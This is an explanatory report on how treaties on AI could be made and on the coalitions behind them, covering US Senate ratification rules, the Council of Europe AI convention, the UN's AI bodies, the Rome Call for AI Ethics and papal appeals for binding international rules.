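# Political and religious coalitions for international AI governance

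## How an AI treaty would be made, and why it needs allies from opposing camps

International AI governance means the rules, standards and institutions for artificial intelligence that several countries agree on. These range from voluntary pledges, which no court can enforce, to treaties, which are written agreements that bind states in international law once they have consented. Diplomats and lawyers do most of this work, but between 2020 and late 2026 popes, evangelical pastors, trade unions, right-wing broadcasters, socialist senators and conservative prime ministers called for limits on AI. Some of them want countries to set those limits together.

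These people sometimes sign the same texts, but they often want different things. Some want their own government to regulate AI companies at home. Some want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and a ban could in principle rest on national laws alone. Others want a binding treaty, which is a legal form that might contain a ban or nothing stronger than a duty to test models before release. Voting for a domestic safety bill does not mean a senator endorses a treaty, and a pastor who signs a call for a ban may distrust treaties altogether.

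### From a public statement to a treaty

Between a public statement and a working treaty there are roughly six steps.

1. Signatures. People or organisations put their names to a declaration, a public text that states a position and binds nobody who signs it. The convenor, the organisation that invites the signatories and runs the drafting, needs no government's permission for this.
2. A place on an official agenda. A parliament, a summit or a UN body takes up the subject and debates it.
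3. A domestic bill or law. One legislator is enough to introduce a bill. A law needs a majority, and in the United States normally the president's signature too.
4. A negotiating mandate. States formally decide to begin drafting a treaty. Where a forum works by a consensus rule, one objecting state can prevent this.
5. An adopted text. Negotiators settle the wording, and governments adopt it and open it for signature. A state that signs at this point announces that it means to join, but as a rule the signature does not yet bind it.
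6. Ratification by the states that build the technology. Each state gives its final consent under its own constitution.

The order can vary, since a country may legislate first and join a treaty afterwards. It matters more that the states that build the technology take part. Most treaties take effect after a fixed number of ratifications, whichever countries they come from. The UN treaty on marine life in the high seas needed 60, and reached that number when Morocco and Sierra Leone joined in September 2025, according to AZERTAC's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold*. An AI treaty could reach a similar threshold and still fail to achieve its purpose. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, according to a UN report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner,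 Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If neither country ratified a treaty on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the treaty would leave out about 90% of that computing power.

The ten cases below all fit somewhere on these steps. For each, it matters how far the effort got and who could block the next step.

### Why the US Senate makes bipartisan support necessary

The United States needs the support of the president and a good part of both main parties to join a treaty. The Constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur" (quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*). The president's negotiators agree on a text, the president sends it to the Senate, and the Senate votes on a resolution of ratification. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that this resolution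 gives the Senate's consent and empowers the president to ratify the treaty, but does not itself ratify it, despite its name. The president can still decide not to ratify the treaty after the Senate consents.

If all 100 senators vote, a two-thirds majority is 67, so 34 opponents can defeat a treaty. With only 90 present, 60 votes are enough. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, and the Democratic majority that takes over the Senate in January 2027 falls well short of that. A treaty therefore needs votes from both main parties.

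According to Whitney's *The President as Chief Diplomat*, the Senate has approved hundreds of treaties since the 1790s and rejected fewer than two dozen. That count overstates a treaty's chances because it leaves out treaties that never came to a vote. President Clinton sent the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in 1994, and the Senate still hasn't voted on it.

Some bipartisan support may also not be enough. In December 2012 the Senate voted on the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities. It had the support of President Obama and of Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate who had lived with a disability since the Second World War. Groups of home-schooling parents campaigned against it, arguing that it would give the UN a say in how Americans raise their children. Sixty-one senators, including eight Republicans, voted in favour and 38 voted against,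 which left the convention five votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

Nineteen years earlier, in 1993, the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by the same tally, 61 to 38. That was enough because NAFTA was a congressional-executive agreement, which needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. Presidents have used this route mostly for trade, where Congress has had a special procedure that limits debate. An AI agreement would have no such procedure unless Congress created one, and Senate rules have long required 60 votes to close debate on most bills. This route would therefore probably also need votes from both parties, though fewer than a treaty would.

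A president can also conclude an executive agreement alone. Such agreements do not go to the Senate, as the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* notes, which makes them quick. But the president can promise only what existing law and the powers of the office allow, and a limit on how private companies train their models would very likely need a new statute. The next president can also withdraw. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, Trump left it in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second exit in January 2025.

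A treaty's extra durability seems to be mostly political rather than legal. Congress can override a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement at home by passing a later law, according to the American Society of International Law's guide *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, although the United States would then be in breach of its obligation to its partners. Presidents have also left treaties on their own authority. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union in 2002 without asking the Senate, which had approved it by 88 to 2. But a two-thirds vote shows that a large part of each party accepted the treaty at the start, so a change of government is less likely to end it than an agreement that one party pushed through alone.

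ASIL also explains that US courts apply a treaty provision as law only if it is "self-executing" (it works without further legislation) or if Congress has passed an act to implement it. A treaty that restricted what AI companies may build would probably need such an act, so its supporters would have to win two thirds of the Senate and then a majority of the House.

### What already exists

The treaty that has come furthest is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and opened it for signature that September. All 46 members, the EU and eleven other states took part in drafting it, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council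 of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*. The eleven included the United States, Japan and the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, but not China.

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The United States and the United Kingdom signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. The Holy See is not on the list. A Council of Europe leaflet includes "all G7 members" among the signatories. The database does not list France, Germany or Italy separately, so the leaflet is correct only if the EU's signature counts for them.

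Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. It had already passed its AI Act in 2024, and declared on ratifying that it would use the Act to apply the convention to private companies. Ratification is easy in such cases, because domestic law comes first and the treaty requires little that is new. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). Four are still missing, including all three from member states, since the EU is not one. Even if all four had arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

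The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For people whose main fear is the building of superintelligence, this last exemption matters most, because a company could train a very powerful model in its own laboratory and the convention would usually not apply until the model was released.

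States must apply the convention to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For other private firms, they may either apply its principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The convention provides for settling disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave with a little over three months' notice. Employment, trade unions' main concern, appears in the preamble among the wider risks that the drafters wanted governments to consider.

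The United Nations has two AI bodies, and neither can make rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established both and limits them to non-military matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. It writes a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and other groups discuss the subject, and two co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. In terms of the steps above, this only puts the subject on an official agenda. The Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue when it reviews its wider digital agreement,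 in the session that opens in September 2027.

The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote in August 2025. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members early in 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The country with most of the computing power thus objected even to a body that gives no instructions.

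The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The panel's co-chairs presented its first report and declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. In the consultations beforehand, according to Tanner and colleagues, governments' top priority was helping countries with little AI capacity, while most other groups' was safety. Because only governments can grant a negotiating mandate, anyone who hopes to turn the Dialogue into treaty talks on dangerous AI has to take governments' priority into account.

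China has meanwhile started its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. More countries signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). One was Georgia, which had also signed the Council of Europe's convention. The United States and China have not yet signed the same AI treaty.

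### How opponents come to back the same rule

A treaty may need support from people who disagree about almost everything else. Two ideas from American legal and economic writing help explain how such people come to agree, though one is more flattering to them than the other.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the kinder one in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements", a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. He argued that people can accept the same rule while disagreeing about why it is right, often by leaving their deeper reasons unspoken. For example, one supporter of a law protecting endangered species may think that humans have duties to nature, while another hopes that a rare plant will yield a medicine. Both can vote for the law without either having to convert the other.

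Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. A bishop and a software company can both sign a sentence about human dignity in a text on AI without agreeing on whether any particular product should be illegal. Agreement on a specific rule is stronger evidence of a coalition, but when a case arises that the rule's drafters did not foresee, its supporters have to go back to their reasons for backing it, and they may then disagree.

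The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, offered a more suspicious view of such alliances in "Bootleggers and Baptists", a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they gain customers when their legal competitors are closed. The Baptists make the moral argument in public, and politicians can please both groups with one vote.

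Yandle's idea is a reason to look closely at the details of a rule, because that is where the self-interested party benefits. The Baptists may still be sincere, and their rule may still be a good one. A large AI company that supports licences for frontier models may honestly fear the technology and may also have noticed that smaller rivals could not afford the licence. Outsiders cannot tell from the company's signature alone which motive is stronger.

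## The Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge by churches, companies and other faiths

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a declaration of six principles for the design and use of AI. A Vatican academy, Microsoft, IBM, a UN agency and an Italian ministry signed it in February 2020, and Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu leaders, among others, have signed it since. It is the earliest of the ten cases. It requires very little of its signatories, which probably explains why it has spread so far and why it is so hard to find anything it changed.

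### How a bioethics academy came to write about AI

Silicon Valley executives brought the subject of AI to the Vatican in 2016, when they met senior church officials in the library of a Dominican house in Rome. According to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work*, this was the first of the Minerva Dialogues, yearly closed meetings named after the adjoining church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva. Later guests included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Religion News Service reports that the group has no website and works under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it.

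Accounts differ about who approached whom. According to the Irish Times, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and early investor in OpenAI, and other executives approached the French priest Éric Salobir at a Californian conference and asked how to reach the Vatican. According to The Atlantic, Salobir approached Hoffman. Hoffman also told the magazine about one of the conversations, in which the group discussed whether AI could ever hand down criminal sentences. Hoffman thought it might judge better than people do, but one of the Catholics in the room objected: "Don't we as humans have a right to be judged by humans?"

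The Dialogues made church officials aware of AI, but the Rome Call came from a different Vatican office, the Pontifical Academy for Life, a body of scholars that had mostly studied abortion, euthanasia and genetic research. Bishop Paul Tighe, who helped coordinate the Dialogues, told Green (2022), in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, that the Vatican "is not the most coordinated administrative unit" and that several offices had taken up AI separately. He hoped that the Vatican's diplomats would eventually turn these efforts into a single policy. The Call was therefore the academy's own project, and it did not commit the Holy See to a position in negotiations between states.

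The Rome Call began with a speech on AI ethics in 2018 by Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest and former engineering student who teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University. A senior Microsoft representative in Italy was in the audience, according to The Washington Post (2024), and the two men began meeting regularly. They brought in Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, who wanted to widen the academy's work. In February 2019 Paglia took Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to see Pope Francis. America (2019) reported that the academy and Microsoft announced a joint prize of 6,000 euros for a doctoral thesis on AI and ethics, and that Smith promised to attend the academy's assembly a year later.

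On 28 February 2020 Paglia, Smith and John Kelly, an executive vice-president of IBM, signed the Call in Rome, as did the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. In *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Benanti tells Tews (2025) that the organisers held the ceremony just outside the Vatican and avoided the name "Vatican Call" because they wanted a text that people of any religion or none could accept.

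### What a signatory undertakes to do

The signed text, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), has chapters on ethics, education and rights, and ends with the six principles. In plain words they are:

- Transparency: it must be possible, in principle, to explain what an AI system does.
- Inclusion: AI should take everyone's needs into account, so that everyone can benefit.
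- Responsibility: people who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: nobody should build bias into a system or act on it.
- Reliability: the system must work dependably.
- Security and privacy: the system must be secure and respect its users' privacy.

The chapters of the Rome Call include a few proposals that are more specific. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, and anyone affected by an algorithm's decision should be able to learn the logic behind it, which the document calls a "duty of explanation". The document also urges governments and others to encourage "new forms of regulation" for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition. It does not propose a treaty or specify what the regulation should contain.

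The actual undertaking is a single sentence in which the sponsors "express their desire to work together", nationally and internationally, to promote the principles. The wording is stronger on the website of the RenAIssance Foundation, which Pope Francis set up in 2021 to promote the Call. On its page *The call*, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. But the signed text has no duty to report, no audit and no procedure for removing anyone. If a company signed and then sold a biased recruitment tool, it would be acting against the principle of impartiality, but nobody would be responsible for pointing this out.

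This is agreement on an abstract principle, in Sunstein's sense. Two signatories can both favour impartiality and still disagree about whether the police should use facial recognition at all.

### How other religions joined

On 10 January 2023, Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Call in the Vatican. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, signed in person. Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah signed for his father, Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who heads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and chairs the council that issues religious rulings in the United Arab Emirates. Abdallah bin Bayyah was concerned about misinformation and the loss of privacy, Paglia about automated border controls that restrict refugees, and Weisz about people forgetting that intelligence alone does not make them human.

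The largest signing took place in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024, on the second day of a conference. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counted eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants from thirteen countries. Benanti later told Tews that twenty-one religions had signed, but the official figure is probably better because it dates from the day itself. The new signatories included Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders, according to Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024), and Hürriyet Daily News' *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* adds Sikh and Shinto groups. The organisers chose Hiroshima because the atomic bomb had made the city a symbol of what destructive technology can do. Before the ceremony, participants heard from a survivor of the bombing and laid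 wreaths for the victims.

The conference took place nine months into the war in Gaza, and Andrea Ciucci, the priest who helped coordinate it, told Religion News Service that it had been hard to seat Jewish and Muslim representatives at one table. The organizers managed it by leaving doctrine out. Ciucci said that if the religions discussed theology, they would "never get out of it alive", but they could work together on something that would benefit humanity.

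The meeting also produced two new texts. Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). According to the Holy See Press Office, the organisers had announced that it would become "an integral part" of the Call. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* says transparency means that users must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately, and accountability means that there should be standards for certifying where a picture or recording came from. These requirements are more specific than the six original principles, and a regulator could turn them into rules, but the addendum has no means of enforcement either.

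The organisers separately issued Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal*. It warns about weapons that attack without human judgement and about leaving the use of nuclear weapons to AI. The participants asked states and the United Nations to act on both "as quickly as possible". They also called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts and the abolition of nuclear weapons. The Appeal is closer to international governance than the Call is, since it addresses governments and concerns things that only governments can stop. It does not specify what legal form their action should take.

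After Hiroshima, the organisers cited a Pew Research Center estimate that 85% of the world's people identify with a religion, and concluded that the Call now represents most people on the planet. That does not follow, because few of those believers chose the person who signed, and many have surely never heard of the Call. The signatures do show that leaders of many traditions found nothing to object to in the six principles.

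In July 2026, religious leaders joined Nobel laureates and former heads of state and government in adopting the Rome Declaration for a Disarmed and Disarming Peace, after two days of debate on AI, nuclear war and security, according to Inter Press Service's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026). The declaration is separate from the Rome Call. On 16 November 2026, the academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace signed an agreement to cooperate on AI ethics, the RenAIssance Foundation announced.

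### Which companies joined, and which did not

The networking-equipment maker Cisco signed in April 2024. Its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, met the pope privately the same day, according to ABC News' *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge*. The chip designer Qualcomm signed in June 2025 and the business-software company Salesforce that October. The foundation's news page, which covers mid-2024 to November 2026, announces no signature by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies with the strongest public models.

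The organisers do not accept every applicant. Paglia told The Washington Post that the Chinese company Huawei had asked to join, "and we said no, because we don't really know" what its leaders think. Admission therefore depends on how well the academy knows a company's leaders, not on a check of its products. The refusal also excluded a large company from China, a country that any treaty on frontier AI would need.

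### Whether anything changed

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024) covers the year to October 2023 and lists conferences, a papal audience, new signatures, a research paper on AI and migration, and a summit at the University of Notre Dame where eight universities signed the Rome Call. It does not show whether any signatory changed a product or broke a principle.

The best evidence that the Call has had an effect comes from Microsoft. Smith told The Washington Post that the company had built a tool that could copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of recording, but had decided not to release it. He said the Rome principles were "definitely part of what has helped us" to think broadly about AI. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said the Call's emphasis on inclusion had influenced a fellowship for researchers, mostly from poorer countries, who study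 the effects of AI. Both statements come from the company that benefits from them. OpenAI, which had not signed the Call, also held back a voice-copying tool in spring 2024 because it feared misuse, so Microsoft might well have done the same without the Call.

Facial recognition allows a similar comparison, because it is the only technology that the Rome Call singles out. In June 2020, less than four months after the signing, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law regulated it. But Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own system in the same week. All three companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which explain the timing much better than the Rome Call does.

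The Call's influence on public rules is also hard to establish. According to The Washington Post, it informed talks among the G7 governments about a code of conduct for AI companies, but that code is voluntary too. The EU's AI Act is binding, but the European Commission had published its plans for AI legislation nine days before the Rome signing. The Act's preamble refers to a different voluntary text, the ethical guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019.

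Benanti may have had more influence than the Call itself. He joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in October 2023 and has played a large part in Italy's AI policy. As a step towards a treaty, the Call is a set of signatures, though its promoters have also helped to put AI ethics on official agendas.

### Moral credit at little cost

The Call has been criticised since the day it was signed, mainly for lacking binding rules. That day Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, said that technology companies needed binding, detailed policies that would hold them to account, according to Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020). Others used the term "ethics-washing" for promises that replace action. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) noted that Microsoft already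 had much the same principles, and that critics saw such programmes as a way to avoid government regulation.

Yandle's bootleggers gained from a rule, but the Rome Call imposes none. Companies can instead gain the Church's good name and perhaps weaken the case for regulating them. That interest does not prove that Smith or Kelly was insincere, and IBM was calling for "targeted regulation" of AI at the time. The Church also stood to gain, since sexual-abuse scandals had damaged its moral authority and AI gave it a new subject on which people would listen. Cardinal Blase Cupich, the archbishop of Chicago, admitted to The Atlantic that there was a "possibility" of companies manipulating the relationship, but thought the Church should stay involved and try to persuade them.

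Companies also use these contacts to make their own case. Executives from Google, Amazon and Meta met Pope Leo XIV and a senior Vatican official in the spring of 2026, before the pope published an encyclical (a papal letter of high authority) on AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tech giants lobbied Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Salobir, who helped found the Minerva Dialogues, guided the discussions. Startmag's *How the Vatican engaged in dialogue with the American big tech companies* reports that he is also a senior figure in a foundation whose members include Google, Palantir and Qualcomm.

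The organisers have mostly answered that critics expect the wrong thing of the Call. In 2020 the academy described it to Axios as a "first step toward awareness and engagement". In 2023 Paglia said that an ethics of algorithms should serve as a guide and not as "an instrument of containment" (Piccione, 2023, *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms*). Benanti told Tews that the Call is "like a cultural movement" and that putting it into practice in different parts of the world is a very different task. He said it will have succeeded when nobody needs it any more.

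That is a fair defence of a text meant to get people talking, and the Call did bring together religious leaders who rarely sign anything jointly. But it fits badly with the website's promise that signatories will "comply". It also fits badly with what Paglia's successor, Renzo Pegoraro, said when he welcomed Salesforce, which was that the signing was about "translating ethics into practice", according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). A signature is no evidence that a company behaves well if the Call is a cultural movement, and for the Call to work as a commitment to certain conduct, somebody has to check that conduct. Benanti, at least, has not treated voluntary principles as sufficient. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and both of the popes he has advised have asked governments for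 binding international rules.

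## The popes' call for binding international rules

In December 2023, almost four years after the Rome Call, Pope Francis used his World Day of Peace message to ask governments for a treaty on AI. Popes have marked the day on 1 January since 1968, and they address their messages for it to heads of state as well as to Catholics. According to the Vatican's *World Day of Peace 2024*, Francis signed the message on 8 December and officials released it on 14 December.

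### The treaty Francis asked for

In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, Francis (2023) urged the world's nations to agree on a "binding international treaty" covering both the "development and use" of AI. Because it would cover development, such a treaty could apply to a model while a company was still training it, whereas the Council of Europe's convention, which diplomats were still drafting at the time, mostly exempts research and development. Francis did not specify which practices the treaty should prohibit, who should inspect laboratories or what should happen to a state that broke the rules. He wrote only that international organisations could help states reach agreements and coordinate "their application and enforcement".

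Francis's footnotes show that the idea came from his earlier encyclicals. One cites *Fratelli Tutti* (2020), in which he wanted stronger international institutions with the power to impose sanctions, and preferred multilateral agreements to bilateral ones because they protect weaker states better. Another cites *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, for the point that regulation should encourage good practice as well as prevent harm. Francis was applying his existing views on other global problems to AI, which may be why the appeal contains so little that is specific to AI.

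Francis began his argument for a treaty with the claim that technology is never neutral. An AI system's effects on people depend partly on the aims of its owners and builders, who may want profit or power. He therefore argued that it is not enough "simply to presume a commitment" to ethics from designers. He wanted public bodies to examine the ethical problems and protect the people affected. Because AI operates on a global scale, he thought states should agree on common rules as well as regulate it at home.

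This went well beyond the Rome Call, which relies on the commitment that Francis said nobody should presume. But he still supported voluntary ethics, and in the same message he recommended "algor-ethics", Paolo Benanti's word for building moral values into algorithms from the start.

The last step of the argument, the call for a treaty, is the weakest. A national parliament could deal alone with several of the many possible harms Francis listed, such as software that decides who gets a mortgage, a job or asylum, or that courts use to predict whether a convicted person will offend again. The case for a treaty is much stronger where the harm crosses borders or where a country that acts alone puts itself at a disadvantage, as with Francis's examples of autonomous weapons and of terrorists who get hold of advanced arms. Job losses, which he also mentioned, probably fall in between, since a government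 can protect workers at home but may fear that companies will move abroad.

Francis warned that when we try to overcome every limit through technology, we "risk losing control over ourselves". He was writing about human pride and the concentration of power, not about a machine that its makers could no longer stop. His message does not mention superintelligence, and he did not ask for a ban on it.

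### A narrower request to the G7

Six months later, on 14 June 2024, Francis spoke at the G7 summit in southern Italy to some of the leaders who could have started treaty talks. He was the first pope to address the group, according to the Associated Press' *Pope Francis becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven* (2024). That day he also met privately with Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, and with the leaders of India, Brazil and Turkey, who were guests at the summit.

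The full text of the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) contains one specific legal demand. Francis asked governments to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", adding: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He did not repeat the appeal for a general treaty. He said more generally that "the onus is on politics" to create the conditions for using AI well, and he praised the Rome Call as a set of principles that different cultures could share.

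Perhaps Francis thought that a narrower request had a better chance, since states were already discussing such weapons in Geneva, with the Holy See taking part. Speakers had a time limit, so he read only part of his five pages to the leaders and the rest went into the official record, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*.

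The reasoning behind the weapons ban is more precise than the 2023 message. Francis distinguished between choosing and deciding. A machine chooses among options by applying fixed criteria or statistics, while a person decides, which also involves weighing what is at stake and answering for the result. His main example was software that helps judges determine whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software predicts the risk of reoffending from data such as ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and even an old parking fine may count against the prisoner. Francis argued that people change and that a machine cannot take this into account. He concluded that governments must safeguard "proper human control" over what AI programs choose.

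A lawyer could turn that into a rule, such as that no court may imprison anyone and no army may kill anyone unless a named person has made the decision. It is less clear what it would require of a company that trains a general-purpose model. Francis proposed no rule for this problem, though he touched on it when he said that neither users nor programmers would fully control advanced AI, and that programs would probably soon communicate with each other to improve their performance.

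In their communiqué, the G7 leaders promised an action plan on AI at work and a label for companies that follow the group's voluntary code of conduct. The communiqué did not include a ban on autonomous weapons.

### How Catholic teaching gets from dignity to regulation

In January 2025, the Vatican published its fullest account of the principles behind these appeals in a doctrinal "note", which ranks below an encyclical. Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, who headed the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education, signed the note, and Francis approved it, according to the USCCB's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*.

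The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) bases its argument on human dignity. A person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, the cardinals wrote, because it comes from being created in the image of God (paragraph 34). Someone whose job a machine does better therefore loses none of that worth, but may lose a livelihood. Only human beings are moral agents (39), so it must be possible to establish who is responsible for each use of AI (44). The cardinals therefore wanted regulation to hold companies and other legal entities accountable for how they use AI and for "all its consequences" (46).

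Someone who does not believe in God can accept this argument's conclusion without its religious premise. A trade-union lawyer, for example, may want a company to be held responsible for its hiring software simply because otherwise nobody will be. This is the kind of agreement Sunstein described.

The second principle is the common good, which Catholic teaching defines as the social conditions that allow people, as groups or as individuals, to reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. The cardinals used it mainly to argue against concentrated power. They objected that a few companies control the main applications of AI and could use them to manipulate consciences and "the democratic process" (53). They also warned that these companies might keep most of the economic benefit (64), and that replacing workers with AI could enrich a few people and impoverish many (68).

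The third is subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to take them. The cardinals mentioned it only briefly, writing that responsibility for managing AI "pertains to every level of society" (42), but it can count for or against a treaty. Pope Pius XI used it in 1931 to argue that the state should not take over what smaller groups can do for themselves. In 1963 John XXIII applied it to the whole world, arguing that a worldwide public authority should deal with problems too large for any single state and leave the rest to national governments. By that test, a treaty on autonomous weapons or on the most powerful models is fairly easy to justify, but one on chatbots in schools is not.

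The cardinals asked for regulation several times in their chapters on ethics, society, work and privacy, but not for a treaty. They wanted "careful regulation" of AI-generated misinformation (88) and "appropriate regulators" to watch for excessive surveillance (93), both of which national governments could provide. On jobs and wages, they repeated Francis's view that these should be a priority for "the international community" (70), without saying what it should do. Anyone who cites the note in support of a global AI treaty is therefore relying on Francis's 2023 message.

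But the cardinals went further than Francis had in warning about the loss of control. They wrote that as models become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep them serving human purposes "may effectively diminish" (45). In the passage on war, they noted that some AI researchers fear the technology could threaten humanity's survival, and said this danger deserves serious attention. This brought the Vatican closer to those who want to ban superintelligence, though the cardinals did not propose a ban.

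### Leo XIV and *Magnifica Humanitas*

Francis died in April 2025. His successor, the first pope from the United States, told the cardinals two days after his election that he had taken the name Leo XIV partly because of AI. In 1891, Leo XIII had published *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the conditions of industrial workers that defended private property, but also fair wages, workers' associations and the state's duty to protect the poor. Leo XIV thought AI was bringing another industrial revolution, with new threats to dignity, justice and labour.

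He made the connection again by signing his first encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". It has five chapters and 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). An encyclical has more authority than a World Day of Peace message or a note by two cardinals, so AI is now a main subject of Catholic social teaching. Leo presented it in Rome on 25 May with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

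Leo speaks in the encyclical of "disarming" AI. He had used the word in his first greeting as pope, when he wished the world a peace that is "unarmed and disarming", and he made that phrase the theme of his World Day of Peace message for 2026. There he drew on John XXIII, who had argued in 1963 that disarmament cannot succeed unless people also give up the fear and expectation of war that lead them to arm. In this sense, disarming AI would mean both keeping it out of weapons and ending the rivalry in which states and companies build ever more powerful systems because they fear that others will do so first.

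Leo began addressing governments about AI well before the encyclical. In July 2025 the Vatican's secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, sent a message on his behalf to AI for Good, the UN telecommunications agency's yearly summit in Geneva. The message called for "coordinated local and global governance of AI" and for regulation centred on the human person. "Governance" is a looser term than Francis's "treaty", since voluntary standards alone would count as governance. That November Leo told a conference on children and AI that governments and international organisations should update data-protection laws.

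After the encyclical, the pope raised the subject again with international bodies, in a message to AI for Good in July 2026 and a speech to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in September. At a Vatican conference on 30 October, he said the most urgent challenge was finding institutions to apply ethical principles.

The Rome Call sets out principles but has nobody to apply them. Francis asked for a binding treaty but did not describe a body that would check whether states complied. Without one, a treaty might not change much more than the Call has. Governments would have to give one of the UN's two AI bodies new powers to check compliance, or create another institution.

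### American politicians and investors

Vice-President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, has welcomed the Church's moral advice on AI and given the main reason why his government might not act on it. In May 2025, after attending Leo's inaugural Mass, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, but that he thought the Church was. In the same interview he doubted that the United States could pause AI development, because China might not pause too. A politician can hold both views if he regards the pope as a guide for consciences and not for foreign policy, but a treaty depends on foreign policy.

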